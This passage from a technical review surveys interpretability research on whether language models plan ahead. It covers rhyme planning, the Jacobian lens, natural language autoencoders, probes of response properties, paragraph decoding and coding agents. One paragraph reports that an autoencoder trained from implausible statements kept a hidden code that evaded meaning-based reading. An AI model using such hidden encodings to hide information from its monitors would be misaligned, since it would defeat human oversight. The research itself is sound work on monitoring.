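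The effect is real but is weak evidence of planning, because the next word was the rhyme itself and the model had no words left in which to prepare for it. Jacopin had also selected features whose output closely resembled the vector for a single word, so adding such a feature would raise that word's score directly. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the edit worked only at the line break.

In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin acknowledges the difference and calls the final token a commitment site rather than a planning site. Jacopin also reports from later experiments that the line break has no causal role in either model. The other studies also found no effect at the line break in small models.

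The comparison between methods was also unequal. Jacopin counted the six simpler methods as failures unless the target became the most probable word, but counted any rise in its probability as a success for the feature edits. Of 136 such edits in Gemma, only nine gave the target word a probability of at least 10 per cent, and the median probability was below one in 100 million. The simpler methods also mostly added a new signal without suppressing the natural rhyme, and Jacopin later found that this suppression was important. Jacopin acknowledges both problems in an appendix.

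The other studies show that simple methods can redirect a rhyme in small models. Maar and colleagues' steering worked in models from 1 billion parameters upwards, and Ma and Rui's patches at the last word produced the new rhyme in 59 per cent of completions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Both studies edited the end of the first line rather than the end of the prompt, and accepted any word with the right sound. The Llama result also counts against Jacopin's tentative suggestion that Llama 3.2 1B, with only 16 layers, can find possible rhymes but not commit to one. Jacopin's choice of position and measure explains the negative results better than a plan that only transcoders can detect.

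### Is couplet planning universal?

| Study | Models | Edited position | Test of backward planning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of line one; line break | Remove line one and the last word of line two, then regenerate that word | Last-word steering works in all models; line-break steering is strong only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B; regeneration is above chance in all |
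| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of line one | Keep line one and the steering, then compare original and steered words | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in the larger models; the steered words don't make it more likely |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word of line one; line break | None | Last-word patching works in nearly all models; line-break patching works only in Gemma-3-27B, with a peak of 63% |
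| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Each token of the prompt | None; only the last word is missing | Strongest effects at the final token; no effect at the line break in later tests |

Much of the disagreement is about whether the effect at the last word of the first line counts as planning. Maar et al. and Ma and Rui both changed the rhyme by editing that position in small and large models. Maar et al. call this successful forward planning. Ma and Rui say that the models condition on the rhyme word, and they claim planning only at the line break. But they formally define a planning site as a position and layer where a patch redirects the rhyme, which would include the last word too.

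Ma and Rui's description fits the evidence better. If the effect at the last word counted as planning, any model that could rhyme would be a planner. But their stricter standard can also miss planning, because a model can prepare for a rhyme without storing anything at the line break. It can retrieve the sound from the first line halfway through the second line and choose its remaining words to fit.

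The claim that planning is universal therefore holds only in a weak sense. In all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, the words before the rhyme favoured it more than chance would predict. This suggests that the models prepare for the rhyme at least a little, perhaps over only the last few words. There is no similar evidence that most models choose a rhyme at the line break. Among the open models in these studies, only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B clearly respond to edits at the line break.

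Maar and colleagues note that the two Gemma models did well on their planning measures, but leave open whether storing the rhyme at the line break is the reason. A regeneration test that removes the last three or four words instead of one could help answer this. A model that retrieves its rhyme late should then fall towards chance, while one that uses the rhyme from the start of the line should still tend to recover it.

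## Translating activations into words to read a plan

The probes and steering vectors used on open models can test only for a plan that researchers already suspect. In 2026, Anthropic researchers published two methods that put the contents of a hidden state into words without requiring researchers to guess the plan first. The Jacobian lens produces a ranked list of single words, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description.

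### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, reads a middle layer as if it were the last, giving a prediction of the next token. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how the hidden state affects everything the model may go on to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation.

A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final layer at that position, and also at later positions, because they attend to it. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final hidden state per unit of change in one number of the earlier state. Gurnee and colleagues average the tables over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

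$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into scores in the same way as the model's last step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and norm rescales the vector. The tokens with the highest scores form the list.

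Suppose a toy model's final layer uses the first of two numbers as the score for "fight" and the second as the score for "light". A middle layer has the state $(1, 3)$, and the layers after it swap the two numbers. The logit lens applies the final layer's scoring directly to $(1, 3)$, so "light" scores higher. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the state by $J_\ell$, which here is the matrix that swaps the two numbers. The result is $(3, 1)$, so "fight" correctly scores higher.

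In a single prompt, a hidden state's effects depend on what the model is doing there. Averaging across prompts leaves the state's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later. The lens can therefore pick up a word well before the model would say it, although the list doesn't show when that would be. In Claude models, the lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and switch to the next token in the last few, so readings of a possible plan come from the layers in between.

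### From "fight" to "light"

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on a couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens listed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

The list alone is weak evidence of a plan, since it also contains words that are only related to the text. When the model read a list of animals in another experiment, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" after the single word "shark". A line about a marching soldier could make "fight" appear in the same way.

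The researchers therefore edited the hidden states. The lens assigns each word a direction, so they could measure how much of "fight" and "light" a state contained, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the state unchanged. In the toy example, this turns $(1, 3)$ into $(3, 1)$. They swapped the amounts at every token position. The model's next word changed from "coming" to "morning", and the word after it changed from "fight" to "light".

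One edit changed both the last word and the word leading up to it, as forward and backward planning require. Both endings rhyme with "night", so the edit determined the specific word, not just the rhyme. In this respect, the result is closer to the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku than to those for the Gemma models.

The plan in this example may be very short. "Morning" comes directly before the rhyme, and the researchers also edited the position from which the model predicts "morning". They would have seen the same result if the model had chosen "fight" only at that point. To show that the model had the plan when the line began, they would have to edit only the line break.

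The direction for "light" might also promote "morning" by itself, because the two words often occur together. Gurnee and colleagues tested for a similar effect in factual questions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Exchanging intermediate words such as "spider" took effect earlier in the layers than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17 per cent. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should work at the same depth. In the couplet, the equivalent test would compare exchanging "fight" and "light" with exchanging "coming" and "morning".

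Across 50 factual questions of this kind, the exchange made the intended new answer the most likely one for 70 per cent of questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

### Suppressing the words on the list

If models plan with these representations, removing them should damage writing that needs preparation more than writing that doesn't. At each token position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions from Sonnet 4.5's hidden state across a range of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so the edit could remove a rhyme planned for the end of a line without directly blocking the next word.

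They tried three strengths, which differed in the number of layers affected, on fourteen tasks:

| Tasks | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar | Almost none, even at the heaviest strength |
| Writing sonnets, summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a cipher, recalling trivia, two-step factual questions | Scores fell well below those of an unedited Haiku 4.5 |
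| School mathematics, with and without written working | Much smaller loss when the model wrote out its working |

At its strongest, the edit cut accuracy on the two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. It changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text much less. Where it did change them, the model still wrote fluently, but its continuations were generic and made no reference to, for instance, the topic of a medical paper.

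Another experiment also distinguishes fluency from knowledge of the subject. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" made the model misname the language of a Spanish passage, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

The worse sonnets and summaries are consistent with planning but don't establish it, because the experiment removes every representation the lens can translate into words, including those of the text's subject. Without these, a model will summarise an article badly whether or not it normally plans its summaries. A sonnet can likewise fail in its subject or metre as well as its rhymes. To isolate planning, researchers would need to remove only the representations of words the model is going to write later, and compare the damage with that from removing an equal number of words about the text so far.

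When Gurnee and colleagues removed ten directions from just the first third of the useful layers, graded story quality fell only slightly. This suggests that the model can write a passable story with part of this information missing. Stories fared better than sonnets, though the two results are not directly comparable because the edits covered different layers.

### Plans that single words cannot express

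The lens can only output single tokens from its vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, and an idea with no short name may be spread over many words or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues propose extensions for longer phrases, which they expect can be improved.

A list also doesn't show how its words are related. If it contains "soldier", "fight" and "night", readers cannot tell whether "fight" is the planned ending, the subject of the poem or both. A plan to contrast two ideas, or to put the conclusion first, would be even harder to recognise.

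The list leaves out some of what a model prepares. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage with lines of fixed width and break each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of the length. During this task, the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. Similarly, the model supplied an adjective where the sentence required one, but "adjective" appeared on the list only when the question was about parts of speech. A model may therefore have prepared the structure of its next sentence even if the list shows no sign of it.

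### A replication on Qwen

Anthropic gave an advance draft to several outside experts, including Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he describes a replication he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They calculated the lens from 25 prompts instead of 1,000, which the original study suggests is enough.

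Nanda reports that the core claims held, including that swapping words had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he attributes to possible experimental errors or to a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate words. He thinks this may be because the questions were too easy.

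The lens may also have failed on poetry because Qwen 3.6 retrieves the rhyme late in the second line, as the older Qwen-3 models do. In that case, there may be no planned word for the lens to find when the line begins. Gemma-3-27B would be a fairer test because it relies on the line break.

Nanda still finds the original couplet persuasive, because it suggests that the model works out which word would most naturally come before the planned one. He is more cautious about edits in general, because the lens directions are approximate. Adding or removing a direction also adds or removes its errors, which matters more when editing activations than when reading them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a far smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and do not know how well the method should work on small ones.

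### Turning a hidden state into a description and back

A sentence can express relations that a list of words cannot, but it is hard to train a model to describe hidden states in sentences when nobody knows the correct descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by requiring that a second model be able to recover the hidden state from the description.

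Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a token and writes four or five snippets of text about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and outputs a vector. If the verbalizer turns the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ into the text $z$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ into $R(z)$, training minimises the average squared distance

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert^2$$

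The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions, and training makes those that lead to a better reconstruction more likely.

Without further guidance, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both models on guesses at good descriptions. To get these, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 fragments of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the hidden states. Always guessing the average would score zero. Reinforcement learning raised the figure to between 60 and 80 per cent.

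### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6, using the carrot couplet from the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending and also mentioned "habit".

They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two vectors. The difference between them, $\Delta$, served as a steering vector, which the researchers added to the hidden state at the line break, in one layer:

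$$\mathbf{h} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the hidden state. At this strength and above, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", which appeared about equally often. In one example, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

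The edit worked only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may act mainly in a different layer, or be spread over several tokens. They also replaced the hidden state entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an autoencoder trained at the layer where the earlier study had located the plan.

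The Haiku result is the stronger of the two because replacing the whole activation requires no choice of edit strength, and the location of the edit came from earlier work. In both models, the edit replaced carrots with cheese, so it changed the poem's subject as well as its ending. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", and changing "starving" to "ferocious" does little to lead up to "mouse". The experiment is better evidence that activations at the line break influence the last word than that the model rewrites the rest of the line to fit that word.

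Because the word "mouse" was in the edited text, the vector might only have made the model more likely to say it. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt stating that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one prompt token and steered the model with the difference, which made odd numbers much more common. The edit named no number, so it must have worked through the meaning of the description. But the model's behaviour in this test depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

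The method has also detected a switch of language before it happened. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer well before the model wrote any of it, and rarely mentioned others. The descriptions treated the user as a native speaker of that language, so they may reflect a belief about the user more than a plan for the reply. The researchers later found a likely cause in the training data, which included prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

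### Invented details

The description of the carrot couplet also included quotations that were not in the prompt, such as "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for repeated themes.

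A planned word is a specific detail, which is the less reliable kind of claim. "Rabbit" recurs throughout the description, but the verbalizer could have inferred it from a hidden state that contained only a carrot, a couplet and the sound of "grab it". The verbalizer is a copy of a capable language model, and its first training examples described what a reader would expect to come next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer might infer more than the hidden state contains. The couplet had also been public for about a year, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. The description is therefore a hypothesis about the plan, and the evidence for it comes from the edits.

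An autoencoder can reconstruct a hidden state well even when its description of that state is false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by starting the training from deliberately implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed hidden states nearly as well as one trained from a normal start, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The model that wrote the statements and the model that reconstructed hidden states from them had apparently kept a code in which words did not have their usual meaning.

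Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information was in the text's meaning, not its exact wording. This rules out some codes, but not one that uses false statements to stand for true ones. For example, if "a story about kings" stood for a poem about carrots, it would still do so after translation into French.

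*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* found that most named entities in the descriptions for Qwen 3.6-27B were false. It proposed adding a reward for factual accuracy, which reduced false claims and preserved the information needed for reconstruction. However, the reward checks for exact word matches, which could be a problem for studying plans. If it compared every word with the text so far, it would count "rabbit" as an error at the line break, even if the model had planned to write it.

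Outsiders cannot repeat the two couplet experiments exactly, because both used Anthropic's own Claude models. But Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* announces the release of the code and of tools for several open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui's patches at the line break worked best at layer 33 of this model. If the descriptions from an autoencoder trained at that layer reflect the plan, they should mention the rhyme at the line break, and a different rhyme after a patch from another couplet. If they still mentioned the original rhyme after the patch, they would be based on the rest of the text.

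## Whole answers, paragraphs and programs

The possible plans discussed so far have mostly been for a single word. Longer texts also have properties that no single word determines, such as an answer's length, a paragraph's topic or whether a program works. Researchers have found signs of these properties in hidden states before the model writes the text, but they have seldom edited those states to test whether the text depends on them.

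### Predicting an answer from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on the hidden states from which a model produces the first token of its response. They chose six properties that the first token does not reveal:

| Property | Task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Follow a user's instruction | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Number of steps |
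| Character | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | One of four animals |
| Answer | Explain briefly, then choose from five options | One of five options |
| Correctness | Analyse a difficult question, then choose an option | Right or wrong |
| Factual consistency | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | Whether the model's verdict is true |

They used Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer. Because the classes were balanced, random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time for the animal, 20 per cent for the answer and 50 per cent for the last two properties.

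The probes beat these baselines in both the instruction-tuned and base models. Predicted length and number of steps correlated strongly with the true values in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Dong and colleagues show most of their scores only in charts, but Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task with Llama-3 8B and got a similar result, the F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 mentioned earlier. The probes also worked on a second dataset for each task, though less well, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one set of prompts.

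Among ten instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger models gave better predictions of length and animal than smaller ones in the same family. However, a larger model could score lower than a smaller one from a different family.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes for animal and correctness at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that a model begins with an overview, then concentrates on local wording until the text itself makes the outcome clear. But they had trained these probes on the prompt. If the model stores the same information in a different form mid-sentence, the probes would do worse there even if no information had been lost. Training new probes at each point would distinguish between the two explanations.

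The probes could predict the length of an answer, but when base models were asked to estimate the length of their own answers, their estimates had almost no correlation with the real length. Most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better. Dong and colleagues interpret this as a gap between what models plan and what they can state. But the comparison is uneven, because the probes were trained on many answers of known length, while the models were given a few examples at most.

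### A plan or a reading of the prompt

Random guessing is a low baseline for these tasks. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a longer answer than a request for a synonym, and a maths problem with more quantities usually takes more steps. A story that opens beside a pond is likely to include a frog. A program that read only the prompts could therefore beat chance, and a probe might succeed for the same reason.

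Correctness is the clearest case, because a model that gets a medical question wrong presumably didn't plan to. The probe is more likely detecting that the question is hard. The probes predicted correctness about equally well from all but the first few layers, which is more consistent with their detecting a property of the question than a decision the model reaches gradually.

Dong and colleagues respond to this kind of doubt by noting that accuracy is low in the earliest layers. They argue that the information must therefore come from the model's computation and not from simple statistics of the input. This argument is weak because the hidden state at the end of the prompt initially represents only the last token, and attention has to bring in information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy would rise through the layers even if the final state only summarized the prompt.

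Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal task causally, using the exchange of hidden states described at the start. The exchange seldom produced the other prompt's animal, and fewer than 30 per cent of the stories changed their animal at all. These rates are low given that the exchange guaranteed the new sentence would begin with the other prompt's first token.

Their probes also did better on Qwen3 8B than on the 14B model. Some of that difference may be chance, since a test set had only about 120 stories, but the result does not support a general rule that larger models plan their characters better.

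For the animal, the probes seem mainly to detect what the prompt implies, and the prompt remains available to the model as it writes. Whether the model plans length and reasoning steps remains open, because neither group edited the hidden states in those tasks. Dong and colleagues leave to future work whether these representations influence the response. An edit that doubled an answer's length without changing its subject would be much better evidence of a plan than any probe score.

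### Decoding the next paragraph

A probe needs a list of possible answers, so it is poorly suited to something as varied as a paragraph. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) turns the activations at a paragraph break into a complete text and compares it with the paragraph the model went on to write. It counts a model as planning at a given scale if information about content of that scale can be decoded before the model writes it. This standard is looser than forward planning because the information need not affect the output.

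Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B. It wrote up to a million texts from prompts that specified a type of document, a title, some topics and an approximate length. The model marks the end of a paragraph with a single token for a blank line. The researchers saved the activations at that token and decoded them in two ways.

Continuation ParaScope copies the activations into a second run of the same model. This run's prompt contains only a start marker and a paragraph break, and the copied activations replace those at the break. The model then writes up to 128 tokens. It can get the subject of the original document only from the copied activations.

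The other decoder uses SONAR, a text autoencoder that compresses a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn that vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the activations in the last 12 of the model's 28 layers to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph. SONAR then turns the predicted vector into text.

To score the result, they used another model to turn the decoded and original paragraphs into vectors $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and calculated the cosine similarity:

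$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The vectors $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$ score $24/25 = 0.96$. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini grade how well the subject and the details matched.

These scores mean little without reference points. The lowest comes from having the model write a paragraph from a blank context, and the highest from having it write the paragraph again with all the preceding text. For those in between, the model sees only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues call this "cheating" by that number of tokens.

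| Source of the paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least minimal shared detail | At least moderate shared detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| First 5 tokens revealed | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| First 10 tokens revealed | – | 51% | – | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| SONAR decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

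The SONAR decoder recovers the subject more often than the continuation method, which is erratic but sometimes recovers finer details. For example, one original paragraph described a Canadian poetry conference held in Toronto in 2015. SONAR's version described a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019. The continuation method's version described a conference but left blanks for the date, place and field.

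Pochinkov and colleagues say these methods reach about five tokens or more ahead. The opening words of a paragraph often name its subject, so five tokens can reveal what the paragraph is about. The decoders recover roughly that much, which does not mean that the activations contain the next five words.

The comparison also favours the decoders. The activations at the break can draw on all the earlier text, but the model with five revealed tokens is given none of it. In an article about migraines, the next paragraph will probably be about migraines too, so activations that recorded only the subject so far would score well. A fairer baseline would predict each paragraph from the ones before it.

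Pochinkov and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the newline after the prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, which is unsurprising because the prompt gave the title and topics. The details matched even minimally in only 24 per cent. An outline about student debt was decoded as a list of school expenses that ended by repeating "Increased Expenditure". Either the model has no detailed outline at this point or a linear map cannot recover it.

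### Changing the topic at the break

Documents that change subject are a better test, because the preceding text no longer predicts the next paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. They applied the continuation method to each token from ten before the break to ten after it. Across 20 pairs, the average similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. In the blockchain example, similarity to the first paragraph fell by about half at the break.

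The activations at the break therefore contain more than a record of the text so far. The information about the second topic seems to appear late, since the method detects almost no trace of it in the last words of the first paragraph. In another test, the researchers replaced other nearby tokens with a paragraph break. With the break five tokens early, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with a peak of 0.62 at the real break in the same test and an average of 0.12 for the original tokens before it. The break itself may cause the model to retrieve the next topic, but the results varied widely, and Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that this happens only in some cases.

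In a related experiment, the prompt asked for 50 words about cleaning a house, then 50 words about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The model only had to move on to the second topic in its instructions, which takes less planning than choosing its own topic.

That experiment also comes closest, among these studies, to editing a paragraph's topic. The researchers saved the activations at the break from both versions and combined them, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. They moved the dividing line through the model's 42 layers, had the model continue from each mixture, and measured whether the text was closer to the kidney paragraph or the truck paragraph. Layers 25 to 35 had the most influence, with changes in similarity of 0.15 to 0.25, while the first 25 layers had little, with changes below 0.05.

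This shows that activations from the upper-middle layers can determine a paragraph's topic. But the model wrote from a blank context, without the original request. In an ordinary document it can attend to the words "monster trucks" at any time, so it might write about trucks regardless of the activations at the paragraph break. Hanna and Ameisen left the story in place when they swapped the activations at its end, and the effect was small. The same swap at a paragraph break, with the original text intact, would show whether the model relies on the topic stored there.

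An earlier post about the method, *ParaScope*, more modestly describes the evidence for explicit planning in the 3-billion-parameter Llama as weak, and the evidence for "implicit steering", or some knowledge of what comes next, as relatively strong. That description seems to fit the later results too.

### Classing code as planned or improvised

Programs are a promising place to look for plans, because an early choice often makes sense only because of a later one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets out two criteria for planning that apply to any text. The criteria use the features of sparse autoencoders. When a feature is active, it adds a direction $\mathbf{d}_f$ to the model's activations. Suppose the model is about to write token $y_n$ and will later write $y_m$.

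- **Future-token encoding:** When the researchers convert $\mathbf{d}_f$ into scores for the vocabulary, $y_m$ is among the highest.
- **Precursor influence:** Subtracting $\alpha\,\mathbf{d}_f$ from the activations at an earlier position changes $y_n$, changes at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$, and removes $y_m$ from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that encodes $y_m$ but affects the output only immediately before $y_m$ is due counts as improvisation.

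Testing every feature would take too long. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, which makes roughly 42 million combinations of feature and position for a text of 100 tokens. (The paper prints 4.2 million, which is too low by a factor of ten.) Nainani and colleagues therefore narrow the search:

1. For each next token, they find a set of 20,000 to 30,000 active features that recovers at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction.
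2. They keep those that encode a future token, and group features that encode the same token at the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members.
3. They subtract each group's directions at several strengths and check for precursor influence.
4. Within the groups that pass, they work backwards to the earliest position where the edit still removes the future token.
5. They test the remaining features immediately before the future token, and class those that matter only there as improvisation.

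Some cases remain undecided. If the future token already appears in the prompt, the feature may represent that earlier occurrence. If the edit turns the output into nonsense, the future token may be missing only because the edit disrupted the model's output in general.

The criteria resemble Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions but are easier to meet in one respect, because the words in between have to change but need not have led up to the planned token. The criteria also count planning only from the first word the plan changes. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line still began "His hunger was", so these criteria would find no planning at "His" but could find it at "like", where the two lines diverge.

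### Gemma on programs and a poem

Nainani and colleagues applied the procedure to the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 60 short Python problems that it solves correctly. They classed the model's behavior as planning on 13 problems and improvisation on 11. The other 36 received neither label, so the study does not show how common planning is. The model could switch between the two within one program, even from one token to the next, and the researchers found no rule for when it switched.

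One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model's program started with `digits.sort()`. While the model was predicting `digits`, a feature in layer 17 already encoded `sort`. Suppressing that feature made the program start with `max_num =` instead, and it never sorted the digits and failed its tests. This plan extends only about two tokens ahead, like the choice of "an" before "accountant".

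In another task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element and wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. A feature at the word `sorted` encoded the `1` near the end. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket after `marks`, which leaves out the instruction to sort by the second element. The `1` was eight tokens past the comma, but much of the text in between is a stock phrase in Python.

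The third example is less convincing. The model had to calculate tetrahedral numbers, which follow the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the "2" in $(n+2)$ back to a feature in the lowest layer at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. At that depth, a hidden state contains little information from other words. And if the request has the usual form, "find the nth tetrahedral number", the model had not yet reached "tetrahedral", the word that determines the formula. Suppressing the feature made the model write a wrong recursive program, but it may have done this by disturbing how the model read the task.

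Such false positives are more likely because the procedure accepts any of several edit strengths and because "1" and "2" are common tokens that an unrelated feature could easily encode. Nainani and colleagues report that some features passed both tests even though only one of each feature's ten highest-scoring tokens was related to the program.

They also gave the model the carrot couplet. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria at any point in the line. The features that encoded "habit" mattered only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sound of "et" and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised, which agrees with the later work on small open models. But the method requires a feature for a specific word, so it would not detect a plan to end on any word with the right sound.

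### The effect of instruction tuning

Nainani and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning creates planning by giving the 24 classified tasks to the base version of the same model. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures were distributed at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planning tasks is about 1 per cent. But the planning tasks may be harder, which would produce the same pattern.

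The base model's failures suggest that it plans but sometimes chooses the wrong goal. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign, and wrote the wrong formula $1+2(n-1)$. Suppressing the minus sign features produced the correct formula. On the digits task, it aimed for `max` and never sorted. Suppressing the `sort` feature in the instruction-tuned model produced the same wrong program.

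Nainani and colleagues infer that instruction tuning improves how models select goals but does not create the ability to plan. They base this on only two worked examples, and their autoencoders were trained on the base model, so they could miss features that appeared only with tuning. Other results also support the inference. In Hanna and Ameisen's study, most base Qwen-3 models were better at choosing "an" than the tuned versions, and Dong and colleagues could predict the content of base models' answers above chance.

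### Forecasting whether code will work

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing code and running tests. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) asked whether an agent's hidden states contain information about the program's quality. They trained linear probes to predict whether the current code parses, passes its tests, fails fewer tests than before or breaks something that used to work. The probes predicted correctness with an AUC of up to 0.83.

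AUC, the area under the curve, measures how well a score separates two groups. If $s^{+}$ is the probe's score for a randomly chosen working program and $s^{-}$ its score for a randomly chosen faulty one, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^{+} = s^{-})$$

Suppose two working programs score 0.9 and 0.6, and two faulty ones score 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a working program with a faulty one, and the working program scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUC of 0.83 means that the working program scores higher in 83 per cent of pairs, not that the probe labels 83 per cent of programs correctly. The share labelled correctly also depends on the cutoff score and on how common each group is.

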